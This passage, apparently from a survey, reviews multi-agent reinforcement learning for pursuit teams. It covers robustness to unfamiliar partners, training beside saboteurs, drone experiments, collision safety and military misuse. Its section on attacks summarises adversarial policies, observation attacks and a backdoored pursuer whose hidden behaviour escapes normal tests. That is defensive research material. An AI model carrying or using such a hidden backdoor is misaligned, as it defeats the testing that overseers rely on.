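Kang and colleagues address this by training the main agent with partners that have different habits. They first train the partners, which lose reward for going near certain states, such as a particular cell on the usual route. The partners have to find another way to do the task, so penalising different states produces different conventions. The main agent then trains on the original task, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners. The method gradually stops penalising states that the task requires, because partners that avoid them perform too badly for the main agent to learn from.

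This agent scored 982 with copies of itself and 957 with partners from other runs. The best older method scored 236 with such partners. The agent's partners had trained with the same method, so they were flexible too. The score of 957 is therefore better evidence that two flexible agents can work together than that a flexible agent can work with a rigid one.

### Members with different abilities

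Replacing a pursuer may also change what the team can do. In *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2022), four pursuers hunt four evaders on an 8×8 grid. Each pursuer can do a certain amount of damage, and each evader has a certain amount of health. Pursuers catch an evader only if the combined damage of those striking at the same moment is at least equal to its health. Otherwise the whole team receives a penalty.

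When the test teams were new combinations of familiar types, pursuers did better if they received information about their partners' strength. The benefit was largest for QMIX and VDN. When the teams also included pursuers of an unfamiliar strength, the information made performance slightly worse. The networks had apparently learned how to respond to the specific strength values used in training, but not how to interpret new ones.

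Policies trained with PPO lost little performance when the team changed, but they had performed worse than QMIX and VDN before the change. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that the PPO policies ignored the information about their partners. The small drop may therefore not be a sign of robustness.

Mahajan and colleagues also prove limits on how much a substitution can matter. If one member makes way for another and everyone's influence stays the same, the best return the team can achieve changes by at most

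a × ε × (s + γdM) / (γ(1 − γ))

Here a is the member's share of influence, ε the largest difference between the two members' abilities, d the number of abilities, s a limit on the reward for one step, and M half the best possible return. The bound on the change in return can be too loose to be useful. Suppose four members have equal influence and two abilities each, s is 1, the discount is 0.99 and the best possible return is 100. For a substitute whose abilities differ by 0.1, the bound is then about 250, more than the team could ever lose. Mahajan and colleagues found that the bound fit much more closely in a fruit-gathering game.

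The formula also assumes that the members' contributions add up smoothly. In the hunting game, pursuers with strengths 1, 1, 1 and 2 can catch an evader with a health of 5, but four pursuers with a strength of 1 earn a penalty. A related result implies that a team can lose a member at no cost if the others have the same abilities on average. Four identical pursuers meet this condition, yet three of them can never surround an evader in the open. (The researchers also discuss rewards that do not add up in this way, and explain why generalisation is harder there.)

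### More members or fewer

A change in team size can therefore have a disproportionately large effect. Eight pursuers in the Pursuit grid world can form two groups of four and surround two evaders at once in the open. If one pursuer breaks down, the other seven can surround only one evader at a time there. The three left over could still make captures at the edge, but only if their policy sends them there.

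Adding members can also hurt a trained team's performance. The 2017 study that introduced Pursuit included another game, in which two-legged robots walk while carrying a package together. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer found that policies trained with a few walkers often failed with more. The load and the spacing of the walkers change with their number, so pursuers might not fail in the same way. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward fell only gradually as their number doubled.

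A shared network can at least run on any number of pursuers, unless it takes labels, which tie it to one team size.

### Preparing for the worst partner

One way to protect a pursuer from bad partners is to train it as if they were trying to make it fail. Ordinary training looks for the policy π that earns the highest return G with the partners' actual policies. Minimax training looks for the policy that does best when the partners' policies σ are as harmful as possible:

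maximise over π the minimum over σ of G(π, σ)

The loss is easy to calculate for two pursuers beside an evader in the hunting game, where a joint capture earns a reward of 10 and a lone attempt incurs a penalty of 2.

| The pursuer's policy | Partner always tries | Partner never tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always try | 10 | −2 |
| Never try | −2 | 0 |
| Try one time in seven (minimax) | −0.29 | −0.29 |

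The minimax policy limits the average loss to 0.29, whatever the partner does. But the result is no better with a reliable partner, so the pair gives up almost all of the 10 points it could have had. Always trying is better if the partner joins in more than one time in seven. A broken partner may join in less often than that, but a partner that is merely unfamiliar usually won't.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, applied this idea to MADDPG. They were concerned that agents get stuck in policies that suit only their training partners. In their method, M3DDPG, the critic's target becomes

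y = rᵢ + γ × the minimum of Qᵢ(x′, a′₁, a′₂, …, a′ₙ) over the other agents' actions

Agent i's own next action still comes from its policy. The other agents' possible actions are continuous, so searching all of them would take too long. The method instead treats the critic as roughly linear near the actions the others would normally take, and shifts those actions slightly in the direction that lowers agent i's value. Li and colleagues report that agents trained this way did significantly better than the alternatives in four games with opposing sides, including a version of tag.

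Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, found the opposite. They compared M3DDPG with four other methods in pursuit and in a simulated factory, each with a smaller and a larger team. M3DDPG came last every time, whether its partners were cooperative or hostile.

The difference between the games may explain the conflict. In Phan and colleagues' pursuit game, a pursuer has to stand on the evader's cell while another pursuer is within sight. An agent that assumes all its partners are hostile would therefore expect few, if any, captures, and Phan and colleagues think it received too little reward early on to learn from. In tag, a pursuer can score alone, so an agent with the same assumption can still earn reward to learn from. Phan and colleagues' version of M3DDPG also chose among discrete moves on a grid, while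 Li and colleagues designed the method for continuous ones.

Minimax training can also be unstable, even with a single agent. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) changes the form of the objective to address this instability for an agent that faces disturbances from its environment.

### Training beside saboteurs

Phan and colleagues' own method, RADAR, assumes that some partners are hostile but not all of them. It gives every pursuer a hostile double, which earns the negative of the team's reward. Training repeats three steps:

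1. The algorithm picks a proportion of saboteurs at random.
2. The mixed team plays ten games, with a new random choice of saboteurs each time.
3. The algorithm updates either the loyal pursuers or the saboteurs, and switches to the other group for the next round.

The method learns values with VDN, whose plain sum still works when the number of loyal pursuers changes from game to game.

Phan and colleagues tested each team by replacing some of its members with agents from other training runs. In one test, half the members were unfamiliar but cooperative. In others, a quarter, half or three-quarters were saboteurs. They used the same substitutes for every method and scored each team by its captures per loyal pursuer.

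With cooperative strangers, pursuers that had never trained with saboteurs did slightly better than RADAR's. In the worst case, RADAR did clearly better with eight pursuers on a 10×10 grid, but only about as well as most of the others with four pursuers on a 7×7 grid. The capture rule may explain the difference between the two team sizes. If three of four pursuers are saboteurs, they can deny the loyal one any captures by staying out of its sight, however well it has trained. In a team of eight, two loyal pursuers can still hunt together.

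The small loss with friendly strangers may also arise because RADAR's pursuers almost never train in a team without a saboteur. This would happen if the program implements the formula for the number of saboteurs as written, since the formula rounds up.

An earlier study, *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), better measures the drawbacks such training can have. Four or eight agents in a simulated factory must complete tasks at machines and then leave, without blocking one another. When three-quarters of a team were saboteurs, no more than half of the loyal agents with ordinary training finished. Agents that had trained with that many saboteurs did much better, but when partners were cooperative, fewer of them finished than agents with ordinary training.

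Phan and colleagues explain that the agents avoided everyone because they could not tell loyal partners from saboteurs. Avoidance is tolerable in a factory, where agents mostly need to stay out of each other's way. It would do more damage in a surround game, where pursuers must crowd around the same evader.

The best number of saboteurs to train with depends on the task. In the 2021 factory tests with four agents, training with half the team hostile was worse on average than training with no saboteurs, but with sixteen agents it was clearly better. Training a single loyal agent among saboteurs brought the fastest progress at first, but the saboteurs then learned to stall it.

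The two studies use saboteurs to represent both faulty and hostile members, which probably overstates the harm that faults cause. A pursuer with a dead motor does not choose the most harmful place to stop, and if it stops beside an evader, it still blocks one side. In the 2020 study, members that moved at random exposed fewer weaknesses than trained saboteurs did. A team tested only with random members may therefore still be easy to sabotage even if it passes, and failing with saboteurs does not rule out coping well with ordinary breakdowns.

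### Attacks on trained teams

An opponent can beat a trained agent without playing well. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained new opponents against frozen agents that controlled simulated robots in games such as sumo wrestling. Some of these opponents won by falling over or moving strangely, which put the agents in situations they had never learned to handle. In a pursuit game, the equivalent test is to train a new evader against frozen pursuers.

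A team can also fail because one of its own members is compromised. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked one member of a StarCraft team. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its share of battles won fell from 98.9% to 0. The reward fell by only about half because the team still received some for damaging the enemy, so the reward alone understates the harm. The same can happen in a surround, which also either succeeds or fails.

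Recent attacks need less access or do more harm. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), distorting the observations of one of five StarCraft units reduced a QMIX team's reward and win rate more than several older attacks did. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is unrelated to the Wolfpack game, reports that disturbing one member and then the teammates that respond to it does far more damage than disturbing one member alone. Policies trained to be robust did not defend well against this, presumably because they had learned to rely on the unaffected members to compensate.

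An attacker may not need to know anything about the team's networks. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distorted observations to make agents' perceptions of their surroundings inconsistent with one another. They found this effective across 22 environments even when the attacker had access only to the observations, and also studied attackers with no access at all.

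*BLAST* (2025) tested a team in the Pursuit grid world in which one pursuer had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until certain conditions occur. Until the backdoor became active, the team hunted normally and the other pursuers earned their usual rewards, so tests under normal conditions would probably not have revealed it. While it was active, the other pursuers' rewards all fell, and most did not recover quickly afterwards. The team also took longer to capture all the evaders.

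The slow recovery fits the distinction that *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws between robustness, which means staying stable under uncertainty, and resilience, which means recovering after a disruption. Based on more than 82,620 experiments, the study concludes that policies tuned for cooperation in ideal simulations often lack both under realistic uncertainty. For a pursuit team, one could measure robustness by the number of captures lost during a disturbance, and resilience by the number of steps the team then needs to return to its usual capture rate.

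A team can resist an attack partly because it was already performing poorly. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) tested attacks on the messages that agents send one another, in games including predator-prey. RIAL, a method in which agents learn what to send, resisted the attacks well, partly because its agents had settled on poor policies and some of the actions the attacks forced on them improved the team's performance. Comparing teams by how much their performance drops under attack therefore favours teams that performed poorly before it.

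### Do shared networks fail together?

If all the pursuers run the same network, a situation that misleads one may mislead the others too. Whether this is bad depends on how many pursuers are needed for a capture. Suppose each pursuer has a 5% chance of failing during a hunt.

| The hunt succeeds if | Failures are independent | All fail together or none does |
|---|---|---|
| All four of four pursuers work | 81% | 95% |
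| At least four of eight work | Over 99.99% | 95% |
| At least one of four works | Over 99.99% | 95% |

When four pursuers must surround one evader, it is better for them to fail together than separately, because a single failure ruins the surround. Correlated failures do harm when the team has spare members, because the spares fail along with the pursuers they should replace.

There is good evidence that sharing a network can make pursuers choose alike. In Bettini and colleagues' experiment, agents with one shared policy all went to the same piece of food. A backdoor in a shared network would also be in every copy. In *BLAST*, by contrast, the other pursuers had no backdoor.

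It remains a conjecture that shared networks make failures strongly correlated in an actual hunt. Pursuers on different sides of an evader have different observations, so a view that misleads one may not occur for the others. A broken motor or camera affects only one pursuer, whatever network it runs. Separate networks also don't guarantee that spare members will help. Each agent in Phan and colleagues' 2021 study had its own network, but teams trained without saboteurs did much worse in the worst case with sixteen factory agents than with four.

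A direct test would be to train the same team once with a shared network and once with separate ones, disturb each pursuer's observations independently, and count how often several pursuers make a mistake on the same step. Completed captures should also be counted, because a team of exactly four could have more correlated mistakes and still catch more evaders.

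## Pursuit by real drones and robots

A drone has inertia, so it can't stop instantly as a pursuer in a grid world can. If it flies at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 centimetres to stop, plus another centimetre for every 10 milliseconds of delay between detecting an obstacle and braking. Its sensors may lose the evader behind a pillar, and a collision can end the pursuit. A real evader also may not follow the rule that a simulated one did. Researchers who have flown drones with learned pursuit policies solved some of these problems and avoided others.

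### Three drones and a target flown by a person

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), de Souza, Newbury and colleagues demonstrated a policy from deep reinforcement learning on a team of real pursuers, to their knowledge for the first time. Their simulated pursuers move like cars or fixed-wing aircraft, going forwards at a constant speed and choosing only how sharply to turn, while a faster evader can change direction instantly. A pursuer moves 10 pixels per step and can turn at most 18 degrees per step, so its tightest circle has a radius of 32 pixels, slightly more than the capture distance of 30. A pursuer that narrowly misses may therefore need up to 20 steps to come round again.

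All the pursuers share one policy and train it on their pooled experience. Each pursuer lists its partners in order of their angle from its own heading, so swapping two identical partners does not create a new situation to learn. The network still depends on team size, so the researchers trained a separate one for each size.

Until a capture, each pursuer receives on every step

r = −0.1q − 0.002d

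Here d is its own distance to the evader in pixels, and q is a score for the formation of the whole team:

q = the average over all pursuers of (1 + cos θ)

The angle θ is measured at the evader, between a pursuer and the pursuer nearest to the evader. When the pursuers are far from the evader, the distance term matters more and draws them in. At about 50 pixels, the formation term becomes equally important. De Souza and colleagues needed both terms because pursuers rewarded only for their formation took up good positions but never attacked.

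The score has a side effect that they do not discuss. Three pursuers on the same side of the evader score 2, the worst possible value, and three in an even ring score 1. But one pursuer facing two partners on the opposite side scores 0.67, which is better than the ring. This may be one reason why teams of three often split into two groups, pushed the evader against the wall and closed in from both sides. Larger teams more often formed a circle. (Wu and colleagues' reward based on an inscribed circle favours an even triangle instead.)

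According to the paper, the pursuer that makes a capture receives a larger reward for it than its partners do. But the paper lists 10 for the captor and 100 for the partners, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

Training began with a large capture distance, which was then reduced. Teams of three trained with this curriculum reached a success rate of about 100% after 1.5 million steps, while those trained without it averaged below 80% even after 4 million. Making the game easier by changing the pursuers' speed worked less well, because the pursuers mostly learned to follow the evader and then rarely found a better strategy. In the final tests, three pursuers caught the simulated evader every time, even when it was twice as fast.

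In the demonstration, three drones chased a fourth, flown by a person, in a circular arena with a radius of 3 metres. The network set only each pursuer's turning rate, 20 times a second. A separate controller on each drone kept it stable, avoided collisions, held it inside the arena and limited its speed to 1.2 metres per second. The pursuers flew at one height and the target at another, so they could get close without hitting it. A motion-capture system, which tracks objects with cameras around the room, supplied all the positions. The pursuers spread out and cornered the target, much as they had in simulation. The researchers show pictures of one successful chase and do not report how many they attempted.

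### Learning to fly as well as to hunt

In *Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion with Online Planning in Unknown Environments by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Chen, Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave the network much more control, training it to set a quadrotor's total thrust and how fast it rolls, pitches and yaws. This allows more agile flight but makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the simulated physics, so they first measured the properties of their drones and used those measurements to build the simulator.

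Three quadrotors chase an evader that is 30% faster than they are, in a cylinder 1.8 metres wide and 1.2 metres high with four or five pillars. Capture means coming within 0.3 metres of the evader. A drone can see the evader only when no pillar is in the way, and it then tells the others where the evader is. The evader follows a fixed rule that steers it away from drones, pillars and walls.

All three drones share one policy, trained with a multi-agent version of PPO. The researchers added three things to the usual training.

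**Evader prediction.** A second network with a memory receives the recent positions of the drones and the evader and predicts where the evader will go next. It learns by comparing its predictions with where the evader actually went. The policy receives the predictions as part of its observation, so the drones have somewhere to search when none of them can see the evader.

**Generated arenas.** The program keeps an archive of arenas in which the current policy succeeds between 50% and 90% of the time. For 70% of new games, it takes an arena from the archive and slightly shifts the starting positions of the drones and the evader. For the other 30%, it generates a new arena. As the policy improves, the easy arenas leave the archive, so training concentrates on games that the team can win but does not yet win reliably.

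**Two-stage reward refinement.** In the first stage, the team earns 2 for a capture and loses reward for being far from the evader or too close to an obstacle. The second stage gradually adds a reward for smooth control, e^(−|change in commands|). At full weight, a drone that never changed its commands would earn 1 per step from this term, half the reward for a capture. If the term were present from the start, the drones might learn to fly smoothly without chasing the evader. Adding it later lets them learn to chase first, then to do so with commands that real motors can follow.

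The table compares the results with those of DACOOP, the best of four older methods. DACOOP uses reinforcement learning to adjust attraction and repulsion rules. The results for each method come from 300 games in each arena.

| Arena | Similar to the training arenas | Captures, new method | Captures, DACOOP | Collision rate, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Yes | 97.7% | 20.5% | 0% |
| Narrow gap | Yes | 95.3% | 44.7% | 2.8% |
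| Random | No | 100% | 56.3% | 1.1% |
| Passage | No | 100% | 81.8% | 0.6% |

There were no failures in 300 games, so the true failure rate in each unseen arena is probably below 1%. But the unseen arenas seem to have been easier than the familiar ones, since DACOOP also did better in them. Only the layout was new, because the evader followed the same rule as in training. The arena also made capture easier, since the capture zones of three well-spread drones cover a third of it when seen from above.

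The drones used different tactics in different layouts. In the passage, they split up and blocked every exit, while drones using the older methods headed straight for the evader and left one exit open. At the narrow gap, they took a shortcut to a point that the evader had to pass.

Removing the evader predictor lowered the capture rate. Removing the arena generator barely changed the final rate but doubled the experience the team needed. With both removed, the team caught the evader in only 80% of games after 1.5 billion samples.

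Chen and colleagues then used the policy to fly three palm-sized Crazyflie quadrotors without further training. A computer ran the networks and sent commands by radio 100 times a second. The researchers report that the drones used the same strategies as in simulation, but they do not give the number of flights, captures or collisions, so their 100% capture rate applies only to the simulator.

The flights are good evidence that the learned flight control works on real motors, but weaker evidence about pursuit, because the evader was virtual. The computer gave the drones its exact position whenever a real evader would have been in view. A virtual evader can't collide with a pursuer or disturb the air around it, and it moves only as its program allows. A motion-capture system again tracked the drones. The researchers say their next step is pursuit with cameras.

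### When the boundary helps the pursuers

The 2026 study of net-carrying drones, mentioned earlier, gives both sides the same flying ability and lets the evader learn too. It did not fly real drones. Each of the three pursuers has a net hanging beneath it and catches the evader by touching it with the net. The pursuers rarely encircled the evader, although they did close in from all directions when they happened to be well placed.

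*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* suggests two explanations. Early in training, direct attacks worked because the evader was clumsy, and the pursuers may have been slow to stop relying on them. The evader also had little room. The pursuers could use an arena of 32 × 32 × 16 metres, but the evader was penalised near the edge of a central zone of 12 × 12 × 6 metres, about 5% of the volume. The designers added this penalty because the evader had learned to stay beside the walls, where the pursuers avoided the risk of following.

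The pursuers then learned to exploit the penalty by splitting up, pushing the evader towards the edge of its zone and waiting where it would turn back. Against the strongest evader, the team succeeded in 88.4% of games. The average capture time was 3.7 seconds, counting games without a capture as 10 seconds.

An intruder over an open field faces no such penalty. If it is as fast as its pursuers and flies straight away from them, none behind it can catch up. The first attack might still succeed, but the second depends on the evader turning back towards the waiting drones. A team trained in this arena could therefore do much worse without a boundary, and its capture rate in the arena doesn't show how much worse. The researchers acknowledge that the restricted zone is a strong assumption. A simple test would be to remove the evader's penalty, let it leave the arena, and count every departure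 as an escape.

The pursuers would then have more reason to surround the evader before attacking. A designer can also require encirclement directly. In Zhang, Zhao and Ren's *TERL* (2025), a simulated evader counts as encircled only if at least three pursuers are close to it, no gap between neighbouring pursuers exceeds 180 degrees, and the largest gap is at most three times the smallest. For example, three pursuers with gaps of 150, 120 and 90 degrees meet the conditions on gaps. The policy uses attention, which weights nearby objects by importance and can handle any number of them. After training with 15 pursuers and 4 evaders, the policy encircled all the targets in tests with 80 pursuers and 20 evaders without retraining.

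In this game, the evader stops moving as soon as it is encircled. A real evader could still try to escape through the widest gap, so the pursuers would also have to keep it surrounded while they closed in.

### Capture with a guarantee

Patra, Surve and colleagues (2026) proved in *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* that three or more pursuers can capture an evader in finite time on an unbounded plane. The evader may move in any way, but it must start inside the polygon that the pursuers form and be slower than they are.

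While the evader is inside the polygon, every pursuer heads straight for it. An evader that reaches the line between two neighbouring pursuers could slip out there, so those two turn partly outwards. If the pursuers move at speed 1 and the evader's top speed is μ, they turn away from the evader's direction by an angle φ for which

sin φ ≥ μ

The line between them then moves outwards at least as fast as the evader can. At μ = 0.7, the smallest angle that achieves this is about 44 degrees, and the pursuers still approach the evader with the rest of their speed.

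The proof that this ends in a capture adds up the distances from all n pursuers to the evader. A pursuer that heads straight for the evader closes in at speed 1, and the evader can cancel at most μ of that by running away. The sum therefore shrinks by at least n(1 − μ) per second. Patra and colleagues show that the same rate holds while two pursuers are turned outwards, as long as φ isn't too large. If the distances add up to V at the start and a capture means coming within r of the evader, the capture takes at most

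(V − nr) / (n(1 − μ)) seconds

In their example, three pursuers start 1, 1.41 and 1.28 metres from the evader, μ is 0.7 and r is 0.3 metres. The limit is (3.69 − 0.9) / 0.9, or about 3.1 seconds. Their simulated evaders lasted no more than 1.25 seconds. At μ = 0.9, the limit rises to 9.3 seconds, and at equal speeds there is no limit. The pursuers can still keep the evader inside the polygon at equal speeds, but the proof no longer guarantees a capture.

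The guarantee covers every possible evader strategy, which test games could not do. But its assumptions exclude most of what makes a physical chase difficult. Pursuers can change direction instantly, know everyone's exact position without delay, and have no rule to keep them from hitting one another. The researchers leave noise, delay, collision avoidance and the problem of how to encircle the evader to future work. The guarantee would not apply to the Tsinghua study or the net study, because the evader was faster than its pursuers in the first and as fast as them in the second.

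### An ambush planned by search

Pursuers that are slower than the evader need to make use of their surroundings. In *AMBUSH* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), they use obstacles to close off escape routes and to hide. Some pursuers, called attackers, guard the gaps between obstacles and drive the evader inwards. Others hide behind corners and strike when the evader comes near.

A planning program chooses the roles and positions. It tries different assignments, simulates how each would play out against an evader that moves at random, and spends more time on the promising ones. Neural networks speed this up. One ranks the assignments so that the program tries the highest-ranked first, and another predicts how a simulation would end so that the program needn't run it. The program makes the final choice, but a bad prediction can still lead to a bad plan.

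The method comes with a guarantee of capture, even against a faster evader, under three conditions:

1. The obstacles and gaps form a closed polygon around the evader.
2. There are at least as many pursuers as gaps.
3. Each attacker's capture distance is at least half the width of the widest gap and large enough to cover its share of the area as the ring tightens.

With the usual capture distance of 0.4 metres, no gap may be wider than 0.8 metres. The pursuers also need a complete map and the evader's current position. The short proof includes, without derivation, the claim that slow attackers can keep their lines covered as a faster evader moves around inside. This claim should be proved more carefully.

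In simulation, the method captured programmed evaders in every game across three arenas, but it played only five games in each. A method that succeeded 55% of the time would win all five games in an arena about one time in twenty. The researchers credit the neural networks with a 25% increase in the capture rate, which matches the rise from 80% to 100% in the hardest arena, a difference of one game.

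People steering the evader were much harder to catch when they could see the whole arena, because the pursuers could no longer hide behind corners. In simulation, the pursuers succeeded 60% of the time against people who saw only what was near the evader. When people saw the whole arena, this fell to 40% for an evader 20% faster than the pursuers and to 0% for one twice as fast. The same thing happened with wheeled robots in a 5 × 5 metre arena. The pursuers caught an evader steered from a first-person view in 12.85 seconds, but failed to catch one steered from an overhead view within 60 seconds.

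| Method | Evidence of capture | Evader | What the pursuers must know | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patra and colleagues | Proof | Slower, any strategy | All positions | Open plane, evader already encircled |
| *AMBUSH* | Proof under three conditions, plus tests | Faster, any strategy | Full map and the evader's position | Evader inside a ring of obstacles and narrow gaps |
| Chen and colleagues | Tests | 30% faster, one fixed rule | Nearest obstacles, and the evader's position when in view | Small walled arena |
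| Net-carrying drones | Tests | Equally agile, learned | All positions and speeds | Evader penalised for leaving a central zone |

The learned policies need less information and react faster. The Tsinghua policy needs no map, and the ambush planner takes almost a minute to list the possible assignments for four pursuers and twelve obstacles. The two proofs, however, have explicit conditions. A designer can check whether every gap is narrower than 0.8 metres, but can't check in advance whether a new evader is similar enough to the ones a learned policy trained against.

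### Why a collision penalty does not guarantee safety

All the trained drones and robots described here received a penalty for colliding or coming too close, but most still collided in simulation. A learner will risk a collision if the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty. In the net study, a capture earns a reward of 10 and a crash brings a penalty of 30. Ignoring the smaller rewards, a manoeuvre that raises the chance of a capture by 10 percentage points is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a crash by less than 3.3 points.

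In *TERL*, the penalty for a collision is 80, while each of three evenly spaced pursuers receives about 251 for completing an encirclement. Ignoring the later rewards that a crashed pursuer loses, a 10-percentage-point gain in the chance of encirclement therefore offsets up to 31 percentage points of extra collision risk. Because a collision removes only one pursuer from the game, a team of 80 could lose several members and still encircle every evader, so its success rate alone does not measure safety. The network estimates the range of returns each action might bring, which can lead to more cautious choices but does not rule out any action.

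Pursuers also learn from a penalty to avoid only the collisions they encounter in training. The net study trained three teams, each against different opponents. The table gives the share of games in which a pursuer crashed on its own or into a partner.

| Pursuers trained against | Crashes against a rule-following evader | Crashes against the strongest learned evader |
|---|---|---|
| The rule-following evader | 11.9% | 84.3% |
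| The latest version of a learning evader | 9.0% | 32.1% |
| A pool of past and present evaders | 4.1% | 7.7% |

The first team crashed seven times as often against the unfamiliar evader, probably because its sharper turns led the pursuers into manoeuvres they had not trained on. A varied pool of opponents helped a great deal, but the best team still lost a pursuer in about one game in thirteen, which would be unacceptable above a crowd.

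A higher penalty may teach pursuers to keep away from the evader and from one another, much as teams stopped hunting when lone attempts were penalized too heavily. But in the net study, pursuers took longer to learn to spread out when collisions between them drew a mild penalty, so the designers ended the game after such a collision instead. They also gave neither side a reward when its opponent crashed, so that neither would learn to win by causing crashes.

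A constraint avoids the trade-off because it removes unsafe actions from the available choices, however much reward they would bring. MatrixWorld, a grid-world platform for pursuit games, builds safety into the step that carries out the agents' moves. Such a program checks all the agents' intended moves together and changes those that conflict. It has to stop two pursuers from entering the same cell, two neighbours from swapping cells and so passing through each other, and a pursuer from entering a cell that its partner was about to leave but could not.

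Such a rule prevents collisions only inside the simulator. A pursuer that trains with the rule and then flies without it may be more dangerous than one trained with a penalty for collisions, because it never crashed in training. A real drone needs an equivalent safeguard, such as the controller that overrode unsafe commands in the flights by de Souza and colleagues. Such a controller must also allow for inertia and delay. With the braking power assumed earlier and a delay of 50 milliseconds, two drones flying towards each other at 1 metre per second each must start braking by the time they are 30 centimetres apart.

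This margin can conflict with the pursuit. The whole capture distance in the Tsinghua study is thirty centimetres, and a surround requires several pursuers to converge on one point at once. If the controller stops them too early, they may hover in a ring that is safe but too wide to hold the evader. Training the pursuers with the controller switched on would at least let them learn which captures it allows.

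## Military use and the question of misuse

Military interest in pursuit is older than machine learning. Isaacs, who modeled pursuit mathematically, worked on missile guidance, and Benda and colleagues wrote their grid version for Boeing, which builds military aircraft. Research on teams of learning agents is now controversial because some people worry that it helps others build weapons that pursue targets, and that researchers publish it too freely.

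### Funding and military laboratories

In the paper that introduced the Pursuit grid world, Gupta and colleagues thank the US Army for a grant. This is weak evidence of a military purpose, because armies fund a lot of basic research. The researchers discuss no military application in the paper, and they put their code online for anyone to use.

Sharma and colleagues, who tested one trained evader against five teams, are more explicit about military use. Three of the four researchers work at the US Army's research laboratory. They write that pursuit "shares task goals with target acquisition", which they describe as search, detection, location, identification, classification and confirmation. They hope software that recognises an agent's behaviour will help catch enemy targets and help teammates coordinate.

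The tag game leaves out most of target acquisition and begins with the chase, because the pursuers always know where the evader is and cannot mistake anything else for it. Sharma and colleagues used a simulation partly because combat data are scarce, and they warn that a model trained on one dataset may suit only one environment.

They also doubt that current autonomous systems are reliable enough. Their example is Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence, which has a claimed interception rate of 85 to 90%. At that rate, 10 to 15 of every 100 missiles get through, which they note may be too many when the target is a bridge or a supply route.

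The US Navy has trained pursuers too. In *Pursuit-evasion with Decentralized Robotic Swarm in Continuous State Space and Action Space*, Singh, Lofaro and Sofge used MADDPG to train pursuers against an evader that followed a fixed rule. The rule divides the arena into Voronoi regions, each made up of the points closest to one player. The evader moves to enlarge its own region, while the pursuers try to shrink it. All players can see one another at all times, and the pursuers learned to capture the evader.

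Singh works at the Naval Air Warfare Center, and Lofaro and Sofge work at the Naval Research Laboratory. The examples in their introduction, searching collapsed buildings after an earthquake and tracking wildfires, are civilian. Lofaro and Sofge also worked with Wu on the reward used to train pursuers to encircle an evader in the open.

### Weapons in use

Papers from military laboratories are evidence of interest, a tender is evidence that an army wants something, and a patent is evidence that somebody has described it. None of these is evidence of a working weapon. To establish that an army has a team of drones that hunts like the simulated teams, one would need to know that several drones adjusted to one another, that they had learned to do so, that their target was trying to escape, and what the human operators did.

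According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that forces in some conflict zones have already used armed drones that can strike on their own, though not widely. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, says such weapons are already a reality and warns that they are spreading fast. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, lists Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East among the conflicts that have raised concern.

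Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that outsiders often cannot tell how much a person was involved in a particular attack. A drone can also pick its own target without teammates or a policy learned in a pursuit game. Reports of autonomous strikes are therefore not evidence that armies use multi-agent reinforcement learning.

Of the learned teams described so far, the ones that flew are the closest to a real hunting team. Their opponents were a virtual evader and a drone that a person steered around an arena six metres across.

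### Would a simulated hunt work outside?

The argument for publishing less holds only if policies trained in simulation also work in the real world, publication saves a would-be attacker time, and the resulting harm outweighs what defenders and civilians gain.

The evidence for transfer is mixed. The flights by Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University suggest that learned flight control can carry over from simulation to real drones, but they relied on motion capture and a virtual evader. Nobody can install tracking cameras around a battlefield in advance, and a real target would not follow a fixed rule. In the simulated study of net-carrying drones, pursuers that had trained against a single evader crashed far more often against an unfamiliar one.

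These failures don't rule out misuse. An attacker may accept results that a civilian user cannot, so a policy can be good enough for misuse well before it is good enough for its intended use. Crashes would rule out even the best team in the net study for work above a crowd, but they might not matter to someone who wanted to harm the crowd.

Opponents can also exploit a learned team, for example by finding movements that the team never encountered in training. This is more useful to a defender who has time to study the attackers' policy than to one who faces it for the first time.

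### How much time a published method saves

Both military laboratories started from published work. Sharma and colleagues built on OpenAI's public particle simulator and used MADDPG. Singh and colleagues ran the same algorithm in an open-source simulator from the Lincoln Centre for Autonomous Systems Research. Open research therefore reaches military users quickly. MADDPG dates only from 2017, and the naval paper appeared at a conference in 2020.

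The naval experiment also needed little training. It ran for 2,048 games of 256 steps, about half a million steps in all, whereas hide-and-seek took many millions of games.

It is harder to say how much time the open code saved. The US Navy could have paid someone to write a simulator and a training algorithm, perhaps with little delay. A small armed group could not do this so easily and would gain more from free code. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations.

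But such a group has simpler options. It can have a person control each drone. If it wants the drones to coordinate by themselves, it can write the rules by hand, as Korf did in 1992 and Tsutsui and colleagues did more recently. The group would still have to find and track its target, which pursuit researchers mostly take for granted.

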